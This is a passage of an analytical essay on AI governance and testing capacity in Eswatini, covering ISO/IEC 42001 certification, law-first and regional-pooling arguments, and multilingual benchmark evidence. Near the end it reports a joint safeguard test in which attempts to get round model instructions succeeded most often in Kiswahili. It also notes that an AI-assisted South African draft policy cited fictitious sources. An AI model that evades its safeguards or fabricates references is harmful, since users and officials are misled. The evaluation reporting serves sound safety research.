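If the lender wants a certificate, it hires an outside certifier. Certification runs in a three-year cycle with surveillance every year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an online summary of the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for these certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, according to *International Standards on AI* by OIML, the international organisation for the law on measuring instruments. Under ISO/IEC 17021, the first audit has two stages.

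In the first stage the auditor mostly reads documents. She checks that the lender has a written scope, an AI policy, risk criteria, an impact assessment and a statement of applicability, and that it has planned or carried out an internal audit and a management review. She wants to find out whether the lender is ready for the second stage. She might ask why the scope leaves out the debt-collection tool, or why the statement excludes a control that the recorded risks seem to require.

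In the second stage she looks for evidence that people do what the documents describe. She interviews loan officers, asks the head of lending what he thought he was accepting, and reads the letters to the supplier. She might check 30 files on rural applicants whom the model rejected and find that 4 have no sign of a second review. That is a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement. The lender has to review the 4 cases, find the cause (perhaps the office was short of staff in December), and show that it has fixed the problem.

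The auditor samples the lender's work rather than repeating it, and she doesn't run the model. She can ask how the lender arrived at 8% and, if she knows some statistics, object to a trial that was too small. But if nobody at the lender had thought about rural applicants, the record would contain no entry for her to trace. A good auditor might still ask which groups the lender had considered and why it had stopped there. An auditor who knew how farmers in Eswatini earn their money would be more likely to ask about them, which is one of the better arguments for training auditors locally.

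The surveillance audits, in the first and second years after certification, are shorter. An auditor would review the latest internal audit and management review, complaints from applicants, progress on earlier nonconformities, and any changes. A new version of the model should get particular attention, since the lender was supposed to reassess the risk when it arrived. Before the three years are up, the certifier does a fuller audit and decides whether to renew.

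### What the certificate covers

The certifier confirms on the certificate that the lender's AI management system, which covers the use of AI in personal loan decisions, meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The certificate also lists the names of the lender and the certifier, the sites and the dates.

The certifier does not confirm that the model is accurate, fair or safe. The certificate does not include the 8% or the 4.4%, or any judgement on whether 6% was a sensible limit. It also does not cover the supplier, or the debt-collection tool that the lender left out of the scope. The standard's introduction says only that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". Buyers should read the scope carefully, because "organization" in the standard can mean just one part of a larger company, so a bank with twenty branches could have only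 one of them certified.

A test report, by contrast, might record that version 3.1 of the model wrongly rejected 20 of 500 creditworthy urban applicants and 40 of 500 rural ones. This would tell a farmer far more than the certificate about whether the model is likely to treat her fairly. But the report would describe only version 3.1 and could be out of date within a month. The certificate stays valid when version 3.2 arrives, mainly because it doesn't describe the model.

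Testing and management systems can support each other. Test results give the lender something to manage, and the management system makes someone responsible for repeating the tests. The proposed laboratory in Mbabane would do the testing, and the certification service could certify organisations, systems or both, depending on how the partners set it up. These are different services, so a minister who is told that "the AI is certified" should ask which one the supplier bought.

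### Amendments and companion standards

ISO's committee catalogue, in a copy from June 2026, lists no amendments to ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 23894, and OIML's overview from October mentions none. So the 2023 texts still apply, but the set of documents around them has changed.

Besides the rules for certifiers, the committee has published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments. The law firm CMS, in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, describes it as a response to growing scrutiny of the legal and reputational risks of AI. Standards on human oversight and on keeping logs had reached their final drafts by June. A guide to putting ISO/IEC 42001 into practice, which small firms might find the most useful, was at an early stage.

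Progress is slower on standards for checking the systems themselves. The committee has published an overview of testing AI, but by June it had barely begun its documents on *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and on the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. A standard on evaluating software that processes human language was further along, but still a draft. A tester of the siSwati health chatbot would want these documents most.

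The draft ISO/IEC 42007 covers how to design schemes for assessing AI systems, and in April 2026 the committee received a proposal for a framework for describing the AI system being assessed, according to ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026). If experts are still working out how to describe an AI system for assessment, agreed pass criteria are probably some years away. ESWASA could prepare to certify organisations fairly soon, but to certify AI systems it would have to develop much of the method itself or wait.

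### The advocates' case

The standards bodies argue mainly that a common standard lets everyone use the same language. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. In March 2026 the European standards bodies approved the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), which bound their members in 34 countries to adopt the same text by September. NIST has matched its AI risk framework, line by line, to the final draft of the standard, so a company that follows the American framework can see which clauses it has already dealt with. If the Manzini lender sends its statement of applicability to a bank in Slovenia, the bank's staff will know what the document is and what it should contain.

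Supporters also argue that the standard fits audits that organisations already undergo. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with other management standards, including the one for information security, and its last annex explains how to combine it with ISO 9001. This helps ESWASA, whose ISO 9001 auditors already know how to check that a management review took place and that someone dealt with last year's nonconformities. But these auditors may not know that 100 applicants per group is too few for a bias test, and the familiar format could make them overconfident.

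Buyers and regulators could use the standard too. The guidance recommends that an organisation require a supplier to take corrective action when a product causes harm or doesn't perform as intended, and make sure the supplier provides adequate documentation. A small lender may struggle to get either from a large foreign company, but it can at least point to an international text instead of inventing its own demands. A regulator with few technical staff could ask every lender for a risk record in the same form and spend its time on the worrying ones.

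Management standards appeal to small countries because somebody else has already drafted them. Eswatini can adopt a finished text, as India did, and spend its money on training auditors. It may also be able to influence the next standard. OIML reports that comments on the draft of ISO/IEC 42007 could be submitted through national standards bodies until 3 November 2026, a week after the launch in Mbabane. That is very little time for a new centre in a country without full ISO membership, but small countries rarely get to comment on a rule before it applies to them.

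Some of these advocates sell standards, and certifiers sell audits, so they have a financial reason to favour adoption. They argue mostly from convenience. They show that ISO/IEC 42001 would be easy to adopt and easy for foreigners to recognise, but not that certified organisations treat people better, which would need separate evidence.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Critics of standards like this object that the organisation judges its own performance, and the text largely supports them. The lender sets its own risk criteria, decides which controls it needs, and accepts the remaining risk on its own behalf. ISO/IEC 23894 likewise leaves the overall appetite for risk to the organisation's governing body.

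Suppose a second lender in Manzini buys the same model and runs the same trial. It sets its limit at 10% for any group and has no rule about the gap between groups. The rural rate of 8% is within that limit, so the lender records the result, does nothing, and keeps rejecting creditworthy farmers at twice the urban rate. If its paperwork is in order, it can get the same certificate as the first lender, and a customer comparing the certificates would see no difference.

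Defenders of the standard can reply that this is deliberate, because ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation of any size, and no single error rate would suit a hospital, a lender and a shop that uses AI to recommend products. They can add that the standard still constrains the second lender, which had to write down its limit, assess the consequences for the people it rejects, and put a manager's name to the decision. An auditor, a journalist or a court may read that record, and a limit of 10% may be harder to defend to them than in an internal meeting. ISO/IEC 23894 also suggests that affected people can help to define what counts as fair, although the second lender is free to ignore this.

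The first part of this reply is convincing, but the second depends on someone outside the lender seeing the record. The lender decides who sees the results of its impact assessment, and the standard requires it to share its list of controls only "as appropriate", so the rejected farmer will probably never read either.

The better answer to the objection is that outsiders can set the limit. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify the legal requirements that apply to it and commit to meeting them. If a financial regulator in Eswatini ruled that no lender may wrongly reject more than 6% of creditworthy applicants in any region, the second lender would have to change its criteria, and its auditor could check them against that figure. A large buyer could set a similar limit in a contract. The objection is right that the certificate alone does not protect the farmer, since somebody with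 power over the lender must also set a limit, but this is not a reason to reject the standard.

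## The case for law or shared regional bodies first

Some people who want safer AI in Africa would start with laws rather than certificates, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard. Others would first have countries pool their few experts, because a small country will struggle to keep a good testing team busy. If either group is right, ESWASA and AICE Africa may be wrong to start with certificates.

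### What a law would add

The best argument for putting law first is that the firms that volunteer for an audit are likely to be the careful ones. Suppose a third lender opens in Manzini with the same credit-scoring model as the other two but does not want a certificate. It runs no trial, sets no limit on wrongful rejections and keeps no risk record. Rural applicants need more protection from this lender than from the others, and a voluntary scheme does nothing to provide it.

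A law could require every lender to measure its wrongful rejections in each region once a year, let a regulator demand the results, and fine lenders that don't comply. A lender that cares only about money will comply only if the expected fine exceeds the cost of the trial. If the trial would cost the third lender E600,000 and the fine for skipping it is E5 million, a regulator that catches one offender in ten creates an expected fine of E500,000, which is too low. Catching three in ten raises the expected fine to E1.5 million, which is enough. The law therefore works only if somebody can check compliance, which makes it harder to argue that the law should come before the people who do the checking.

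Members of the Pan-African Parliament have publicly supported the law-first view. More than 20 of them, including Eswatini's representatives, met in Lusaka in July 2025 and committed to fast-tracking AI legislation, according to *MPs push for AI and digital health laws at Lusaka summit* (Owolabi, 2025). The Pan-African Parliament can't pass binding laws, so the pledge depends on national parliaments. In Tech Labari's review of AI policy in Africa, Gideon Onunwa and Mo Shehu also call for governments to embed their AI strategies "in law, not just policy".

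### Eswatini's law in late 2026

Eswatini doesn't seem to have an AI law, an AI policy or a public draft of either. It has two digital laws from 2022, and the government has announced several more.

| Law or policy | Latest known status | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act, 2022 | Enacted | Personal data that an AI system uses |
| Computer Crime and Cybercrime Act, 2022 | Enacted | Attacks on computer systems |
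| Critical Infrastructure Protection Bill, 2025 | Tabled by September 2025 | Essential systems, some of which may use AI |
| Cybersecurity Bill | Announced in 2025 | Security of digital systems |
| National data policy | In development in April 2026 | Access to data, privacy and fairness |
| AI legislation | Planned, with no date | AI itself |

*ICT Ministry prioritises innovation and cybersecurity* (Mavimbela, 2025) reported that the ICT ministry treats the two Acts of 2022 as the core of its legal framework. The Data Protection Act could help a loan applicant whose income a clerk entered incorrectly. It would probably help much less if a model wrongly assessed a farmer whose data were all correct.

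The cybercrime law is stricter but applies less directly to AI. For the most serious offences, courts can impose fines of up to E5 million and prison terms of up to 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Eswatini's computer crime and cybercrime act, 2022*, and directors can be personally responsible for what their company does. But a lender that buys a bad credit model has not committed a cybercrime. The more useful part of the Act may be the power it gives the Eswatini Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to enforce standards for critical infrastructure. If the national water company let an AI system control its pumps, the commission might be able to require the system to meet a standard.

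Senators told the ICT ministry that the E5 million corporate fine proposed in the critical infrastructure bill (about $270,000 at the 2024 exchange rate) was excessive, the Eswatini Observer reported. A fine of that size might ruin a small local firm but would hardly affect a large foreign AI supplier. Whoever drafts an AI law for Eswatini will face the same problem, and a fine based on turnover might work better than any fixed amount.

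The ICT minister, Savannah Maziya, announced the planned AI legislation in 2025 at an economic event that the government held with the World Bank. Independent News Eswatini reported that her immediate proposals included bills on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and that she listed AI with robotics, space and satellites as subjects of "future-ready laws". An AI bill was thus behind other bills that were still unfinished.

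The government plans to use AI sooner than that. Digital Watch's *Eswatini advances digital vision with new laws, 5G and skills training* describes a plan to turn Mbabane into a "Smart City" with AI-enabled surveillance, and another to add 90 digital public services within three years to the roughly 11 that exist. The case for law is stronger for surveillance cameras than for loans, because residents of Mbabane can't switch to a different police camera the way borrowers can try another lender. A certificate would show that the government followed its own procedures for the cameras, but not whether it should have installed them.

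Binding rules for some AI systems could also come from data protection guidelines. The European Union and GIZ, the German development agency, are helping Eswatini to write its national data policy. According to *EU proud to support Eswatini in developing national data policy*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the support also covers data protection guidelines for finance and health and a way for whistleblowers to report breaches. The Manzini lenders and the siSwati health chatbot operate in those two sectors. Guidelines are not laws, but a financial regulator could make a good one a licence condition without waiting for an AI act.

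Two other small countries in the region have moved a little faster. Lesotho adopted an AI policy and held a five-day workshop in August 2026 on a strategy to carry it out, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning*. Malawi's ICT minister went further and promised a bill before December, as Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill* reports, although the strategy meant to prepare for it was still in draft.

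### The review of twenty countries

Supporters of law first often point out that African governments have written many strategies and few rules. Tech Labari's review, from October 2025, is the most systematic evidence for this. Onunwa and Shehu scored twenty countries on twelve criteria in four groups:

- *Policy design:* a finished strategy, its level of detail, and an institution in charge of it.
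- *Implementation:* a budget, broad participation, and projects under way.
- *Governance:* a legal framework, ethics, and monitoring.
- *External engagement:* regional cooperation, international cooperation, and foreign investment in AI.

The maximum score is 24 points, or two per criterion if all criteria count equally. Over half the countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, laws or a monitoring system. Most depended on donors or on general technology budgets, which officials can easily divert. Thirty-five African countries had data protection laws, but few had AI-specific regulations or a regulator that could audit an algorithm.

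| Country | Score | Money | AI law | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | No clear budget lines | None binding | Milestones at one, three and five years |
| Ethiopia | 20 | About $7.7 million for its AI institute in one year | None | No clear indicators |
| Kenya | 19 | About $1.1 billion by 2030, mainly for infrastructure | Bill still in draft | No clear reporting |
| Mauritius | 19 | 25 million rupees for AI in the public sector | Rules for investment advice only | No detailed framework |

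Law and foreign investment are two of the twelve equally weighted criteria, so a country could gain as much from a new foreign data centre as from an AI act, and a country without any AI law could still score 22 points. For readers concerned mainly with protection from bad AI, the column on law is more useful than the totals. The evidence behind the scores is uneven. It includes Facebook and Instagram posts, and two of the links for Egypt carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. The scores could still be right, and the broad finding of many plans and few binding rules fits what the OECD found.

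Mauritius is the most useful case for Eswatini because the two countries have similar populations. Since 2021 Mauritius has had binding rules for one narrow use of AI, automated investment advice, without a general AI law. Eswatini could adopt similar rules for credit scoring. It would need a clear duty and an existing regulator that knows the lenders, which is much less than a full AI act would require.

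### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa, the larger of Eswatini's two neighbours, has universities, law firms and technical staff that Eswatini can't match. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later.

The draft policy's reference list contained fictitious sources. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, said that this "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, attributes the mistake to the use of AI in drafting. Malatsi later admitted that nobody had examined the bibliography, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Neither officials nor ministers caught the fictitious sources before the cabinet approved the draft for public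 comment.

The draft would not have protected anyone straight away. The law firm Bowmans told its clients in *South Africa* (2026) that the draft was not binding law, and the department that published it called it a work in progress. Under the original timetable, the government would finish the policy by March 2027 and begin introducing regulatory frameworks in the following financial year, according to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026). Now the redraft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). In March 2027 the policy will be about where it was in March 2026. If the later steps also slip by about a year, the first rules will arrive in the financial year 2028/29.

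The politics have since become more confused. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November officials told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, while committee members considered a dedicated AI act. President Cyril Ramaphosa had meanwhile promised a national AI action plan within 90 days.

This episode complicates the case for putting law first. Supporters of that approach are right that a certificate can't replace a law, but if South Africa needs until 2028 or later to produce binding rules, Eswatini could easily need longer, and lenders will keep using credit models in the meantime. Ordinary management could also have prevented the mistake. Under an AI management system, the department might have had a rule that someone must open every reference in a document before publication. If the department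 had ignored that rule, an audit could have revealed it.

### The case for pooling experts

The second group worries that there are too few qualified people for each country to have its own testing team. A useful team might need six people: two engineers, a statistician, a security specialist, someone to organise the language work, and someone who knows the sector, such as a nurse or a former banker. If this team could test 40 systems a year and Eswatini had only 10 worth testing, the team would be idle for three quarters of the year. More likely, the government would hire two people instead of six and get worse tests. Four countries of this size could share the full team and keep it busy.

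A shared regional body could still cover siSwati. South Africa has at least as many siSwati speakers as Eswatini, and siSwati is one of its official languages. A regional team could write one set of siSwati questions and use it to test chatbots for both countries.

As well as supporting law, Tech Labari's review calls for regional and continental funds and coordinated regional support for countries without an AI policy, such as Eswatini. Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher who founded Technecultura, has called for multilingual evaluation and investment in regional infrastructure. Emily Middleton, a senior British official, said she wanted a "centre of gravity" for African research on AI safety. Both spoke a year before the Eswatini centre's launch in Mbabane, so they were not arguing against it, but Middleton's aim is hard to reconcile with each country having its own laboratory.

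Pooling has drawbacks too. A shared team has to choose whose systems to test first, and a small country will seldom be its priority. If the team can do 40 tests a year and receives 100 requests, Eswatini's health chatbot could wait more than two years. The team may also know little about local conditions, such as when farmers near Manzini get paid. A shared body also usually gives the most attention to its funders.

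### The hub in Cape Town

Middleton and Okolo were speaking at the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened on 28 September 2025. The hub is the closest southern Africa has to a shared body for AI safety. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, reports that the hub will spend three years on research, training and influencing policy. Its partners include Masakhane, the network behind many of the benchmarks in African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, which runs a yearly gathering of African machine learning researchers.

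The hub's two technical subjects are AI safety and AI security. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes safety as making systems work reliably and without causing new harm, and security as defending them against deliberate attack. For example, it would be a safety problem if the siSwati chatbot recommended a dangerous dose by mistake, and a security problem if someone tricked it into revealing patients' records.

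Jonathan Shock, the interim director of the university's AI initiative, also wants the hub to study election disinformation, surveillance and the effect of AI on jobs. He thinks AI safety work elsewhere has neglected these and concentrated on existential risks. A researcher in Cape Town might spend two years studying how AI surveillance affects protest in African cities, but the hub has announced no plan to certify anything. The planned work in Mbabane is narrower and more practical, since an assessor there would have to decide, perhaps within days, whether a particular chatbot meets a particular standard.

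Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry support the hub through AI4D, a programme with 13 such labs around the world. Their support keeps the hub going without money from African treasuries, but it also leaves the continent's best-known shared body dependent on two foreign governments. Kamara's question about whether AI in Africa is "by us" applies to the hub too.

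The hub is hard to judge by results so far. Accounts of the launch include no budget, staff numbers or targets, and more than a year later it does not seem to have produced a widely known test or evaluation. That is not a serious failing for a three-year research programme in its second year. But the Cape Town hub does not yet offer a testing service either, which is a weakness in the argument that Eswatini should rely on it instead of building its own capacity. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance and was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy, acknowledged the limits, saying she wants methods for dealing with AI risks "that work with the resources that we have".

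### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya was the only African country among the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods for testing AI and run joint tests. One of these tests covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, which Kenya contributed.

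Membership gives Kenyan officials early access to methods that would take them years to develop alone. They can learn how British or Singaporean testers write questions, mark answers and decide whether results in two languages really differ. An advocate of pooling would say that Kenya should pass these methods on to its neighbours, because that would be far cheaper than each of them seeking a seat.

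But Kenya joined on its own behalf and has no formal duty to represent or train anyone else. AICE Africa is based in Nairobi, which may help it meet the right officials, but it is a private organisation and has no seat. If Kamara can arrange for Kenya's testers to teach in Mbabane, the partnership will be worth more than AICE Africa's record suggests. Neither partner has announced such an arrangement.

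### Common African standards

The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body based in Nairobi, pools the work of writing standards. Experts from national standards bodies sit on its committees and agree on a common text, often starting from an international standard. After members have commented on and approved the text, ARSO publishes it as an African standard. National bodies can then adopt it in place of their own versions.

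Shared regional standards are meant to make trade easier. Under the African Continental Free Trade Area, governments have agreed to lower tariffs and to cooperate on standards and testing. Lower tariffs do little for a chilli sauce maker who has to meet different labelling rules in every country. The slogan of the African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO) is "One standard, one test, one certificate, accepted everywhere", although acceptance also depends on whether countries trust each other's certifiers.

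ARSO has worked mostly on physical goods, such as food, textiles and building materials. It would have little to add on AI management systems, because ISO/IEC 42001 already exists and any country can adopt it. It could be more useful for tests of AI systems, because the international standards for these are unfinished and may never cover siSwati or Hausa in much depth. An African standard could set out how many questions a health chatbot should answer in each language, who should mark the answers, and how to report the errors. A developer in Nairobi could then run the same kind of test for customers in ten countries.

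ESWASA is better placed to work on standards than on most other parts of AI safety. It already drafts and adopts standards, and it could propose a method without owning a laboratory. Five days of committee work by someone who has tested a siSwati chatbot might help other African countries more than a year of tests in Mbabane.

### How the founders could reply

Mhlanga and Kamara could say that standards can come before law and supply its content. A parliament can easily require a credit model to be "fair", but it is much harder to specify how to measure fairness, on how many people, and what result is good enough. A standards body can work on those questions while politicians debate the law. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before the technical standards were finished, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because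 the standards were late.

CIPESA's *Stakeholders Call for Digital Transformation That Bridges Business and Digital Rights* reports Ambrose Ruyooka of Uganda's ICT ministry as saying that his country is also putting standards, guidance and institutional learning ahead of binding laws. In Eswatini, the commerce minister can make a standard mandatory. If the Act of 2003 covers AI, which is uncertain, a well-tested voluntary standard for credit models could become binding within months, without a new Act.

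This is a good reply to the claim that standards are useless without law, but a less convincing reason to be relaxed about when the law arrives. Once a few large companies have certificates, they can argue that the problem is under control and that a law would only add costs, and a busy minister might believe them. The founders could reduce this danger by saying publicly which AI systems they think need more than a certificate, and the surveillance cameras in Mbabane would be a sensible start.

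They could also reply that a small country can serve a region, and cite SADCAS, the regional accreditation body, as a good precedent. It is based in Gaborone, the capital of Botswana, which has about two and a half million people and probably too small a market to support it alone. But governments in the region set up SADCAS together and gave it a mandate to serve them. ESWASA and a Kenyan organisation launched the Mbabane centre on their own, and no other government has announced plans to use it. The July 2027 summit would be the natural place to ask for such a mandate. If several governments agreed to send their auditors for training or their chatbots for testing, Mbabane could become the shared body that advocates of pooling want.

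### Where the plans compete

These proposals are largely compatible. Lawmakers need advice on what can be measured, regulators need inspectors, a shared laboratory needs people in each country who know the local language and customers, and auditors are more useful when a law gives their findings consequences. The planned course in Mbabane is for regulators as well as auditors, allAfrica reported, so a graduate could later work for the communications commission and inspect lenders under an AI act. Training is the safest part of the centre's plan because Eswatini would need the same people whichever side is right.

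Legislation, a national laboratory and a regional hub would all compete for the first few skilled people. A siSwati-speaking statistician who understands machine learning could help the ICT ministry draft its AI bill, join the laboratory in Mbabane or work in Cape Town, but she couldn't do all three, and a bank would probably pay her more than any of them. Donors face a similar choice. The European Union and GIZ are paying for work on data policy, the World Bank has funded cybersecurity training in Eswatini, and Canada and Britain support the Cape Town hub. A donor with money for six testers in southern Africa would probably get better work by putting them all in one place than by splitting them between two.

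Divided responsibility between ministries is another obstacle. ESWASA answers to the commerce ministry, while the ICT ministry is responsible for the planned AI legislation and works closely with the communications commission. Kizito's report on the launch mentions neither the ICT ministry nor the commission. Without an agreement between the two ministries, Eswatini could train its AI assessors under one and write the law they are supposed to enforce under the other.

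The choice matters most for the laboratory, which is the most expensive part of the plan, the hardest to staff and the easiest to share. Eswatini could leave the computers and engineers to a regional body for now, and keep a few people in Mbabane to write the siSwati questions, find nurses to mark the answers and explain the results to ministers. That might not satisfy Kamara, since the laboratory would belong to someone else. But if a regional body offered the tests, a ministry would have its evidence years earlier than if it waited for six specialists to move to Mbabane.

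## Whether local testing finds faults that other tests miss

A laboratory that tests AI under local conditions is worth the money only if it finds faults that tests run in English elsewhere would miss. The siSwati health chatbot could do well in English and still get more answers wrong in siSwati. It could also refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in siSwati, or give advice that is correct in Boston but useless in a clinic near Manzini. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy many times, the weakening of safeguards a few times, and unsuitable advice only in small studies.

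### Accuracy in African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) assembled 22 sets of test questions covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. The 2025 edition includes AfroBench-Lite, a subset that is cheaper to run, with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. For example, each language has 250 school mathematics problems and 500 general knowledge questions. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for some newer models on the same subset.

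| Model | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |

Gemma 2, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, has by far the largest gap. This is awkward for advocates of AI sovereignty, because a ministry that wants to keep patients' data on its own server would probably choose a downloadable model.

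The gap between English and the African-language average was five points smaller for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o, but the African-language average rose by only one point. The rest of the narrowing came from a lower score in English, where the general knowledge score fell from 88 to 71. Perhaps GPT-4.1 set out its answers in a form the scoring software wasn't designed to handle. A laboratory that published only the gap would have overstated the progress in African languages.

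The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o sorted texts by topic almost as well in the African languages as in English (83 against 89), but in mathematics it scored 57 in the African languages and 89 in English. A model that sorts patients' letters by subject quite well may still miscalculate a child's dose. Ordinary users may get worse results than these scores, because Ojo and colleagues tried up to five wordings of each instruction and reported the best result. Where a task had training data, smaller models trained for that task alone beat the general ones by about 11 points on average.

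Newer models do better, though the gap has not closed. In *AfrIFact* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked claims about cultural news. When given the relevant evidence, it scored about 98 in English and 82 on average across ten African languages. Without the evidence, its English score stayed at 98, but its score in isiZulu, a close relative of siSwati, fell from 82 to 69. The model seems to have started with much less information about the news in isiZulu.

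Translation has improved more clearly. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) rates translations of scientific texts for fluency and errors. In Amharic, GPT-4o scored 1.3 for fluency and GPT-5.4 scored 3.6, while accuracy errors fell from 5.5 to 1.4. The isiZulu fluency rating rose less, from 3.4 to about 4, because it started higher.

Suppliers publish figures too. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed its models' scores on a translated general-knowledge exam, as a percentage of each model's score in English. Swahili results ranged from 64.7% to 89.5% in that edition and from 78.3% to 91.1% in a 2026 edition. Results for Yoruba, a Nigerian language, ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% in the first and from 52.7% to 80.3% in the second. The best results barely changed between editions. The worst, which come from models that a clinic on a small budget may well buy, improved considerably, perhaps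 partly because old models had dropped off the list.

Anthropic has since switched to a 42-language exam for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It also tells customers to "test with any languages relevant to your specific use cases", which does not imply that Anthropic has done the siSwati test itself.

Reliability is another problem. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, in English and ten other languages. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus completed 88% of the tasks on the first try in English and about 74% in the other languages. It completed 76% on all three of three tries in English and 58% in the others. These figures combine the ten languages, so they may not hold for any particular African language. But they suggest that a tester who asks each question only once could miss much of the difference between English and other languages.

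### The evidence for siSwati

siSwati is not one of the languages in AfroBench-Lite. It does appear in FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, which Azime and colleagues used for a simple check of GPT-4o. They prompted the model in many languages, and software identified the language of each reply. GPT-4o answered reliably in Swahili, but with siSwati it frequently failed or switched to English. This check doesn't measure whether the answer was correct, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a patient who reads only siSwati gains nothing from a perfect answer in English.

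The same researchers rate siSwati "mostly ready", the second of their four grades. This means it is a good candidate for future safety tests, not that AI works well in it. One criterion is whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They count South Africa as having one, but its government withdrew the draft policy in April 2026, so the grade may be a little generous.

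*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that about 1.7 million people in South Africa speak siSwati at home, and presents an open collection of text and an open language model that both cover the language. The model has only 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but the text could help a laboratory in Mbabane find natural siSwati wording for its questions.

There seems to be no published medical or safety test in siSwati, so anyone evaluating the health chatbot has to infer its performance from test results in isiZulu, Swahili or Hausa, or write a siSwati test.

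### Speech and scoring systems

Many patients would rather speak to a health service than type. The usual measure of speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. It can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words.

*Voice of a Continent* (2025) reports word error rates for speech recognition systems on two sets of siSwati recordings. On the first set, OpenAI's Whisper had a rate of 338%, Meta's MMS, the best of the general systems, had 73%, and a system that the researchers had tuned on African speech had 18%. For every ten words spoken, that is about 34 errors with Whisper, seven with MMS and two with the tuned system. Whisper must have added many words that nobody said. On the second set, MMS had a rate of 65% and the tuned system 21%.

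The tuned system may have had an advantage if its training recordings resembled the test recordings, and newer general systems are probably better than the ones tested. But the difference is so large that twenty recordings from a clinic in Manzini would be enough to show that Whisper was unusable in siSwati, which a tester who only typed questions would have missed.

Systems that score people can fail less visibly. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) tested models that use a person's writing to estimate their health literacy (how well they understand health information), anxiety, trust in the health service and skill with numbers. A hospital might use such scores to decide who needs a longer talk with a nurse. The best model could tell which of two people had higher health literacy about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier English model had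 reached 80% on a similar test.

The Swahili and English tests used different people and texts, so the comparison is rough. But a bad score is still a practical danger, because the nurse sees only a number and would have little reason to doubt it. A bad transcript is easier to catch, since it looks wrong to anyone who reads siSwati or Swahili. The credit model in the Manzini example has the same problem as the nurse's score.

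### Safeguards

A model's safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with crimes, revealing private information or obeying an attacker. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of safeguards by the international network to which Kenya belongs. The testers gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's instructions. Reviewers who knew each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

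Across all the languages, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Attempts to get round the instructions succeeded most often, and in Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them.

In some categories the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, more than the usual difference between languages. A ministry might therefore gain more from comparing two suppliers in its own language than from knowing that safeguards are generally weaker outside English.

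The Kenyan reviewers found the Kiswahili answers inconsistent as well as weaker. Some answers began with a refusal and then gave part of the help requested, some mixed in English, and some repeated the prompt. When asked what to do after someone had hacked an online tax account, one model gave instructions for viewing past transactions, which is harmless but would leave the taxpayer no safer.

On privacy, English answers were less acceptable than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other, so English was not always the safest language. The network ran the test in the months up to February 2025, on models that suppliers have since replaced. The results are therefore better evidence that a laboratory should check safeguards in each language than of how weak today's safeguards are.

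Many companies use a second model, often called a guardian model, to screen what users ask and what the chatbot replies. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark that tests these filters, 155 experts in fields such as health care wrote difficult questions, which the researchers used to derive rules suited to the local context. The paper concluded that benchmarks centred on English overestimate how safe the filters are in African languages. Filters that could read the local rules did better but still had trouble.

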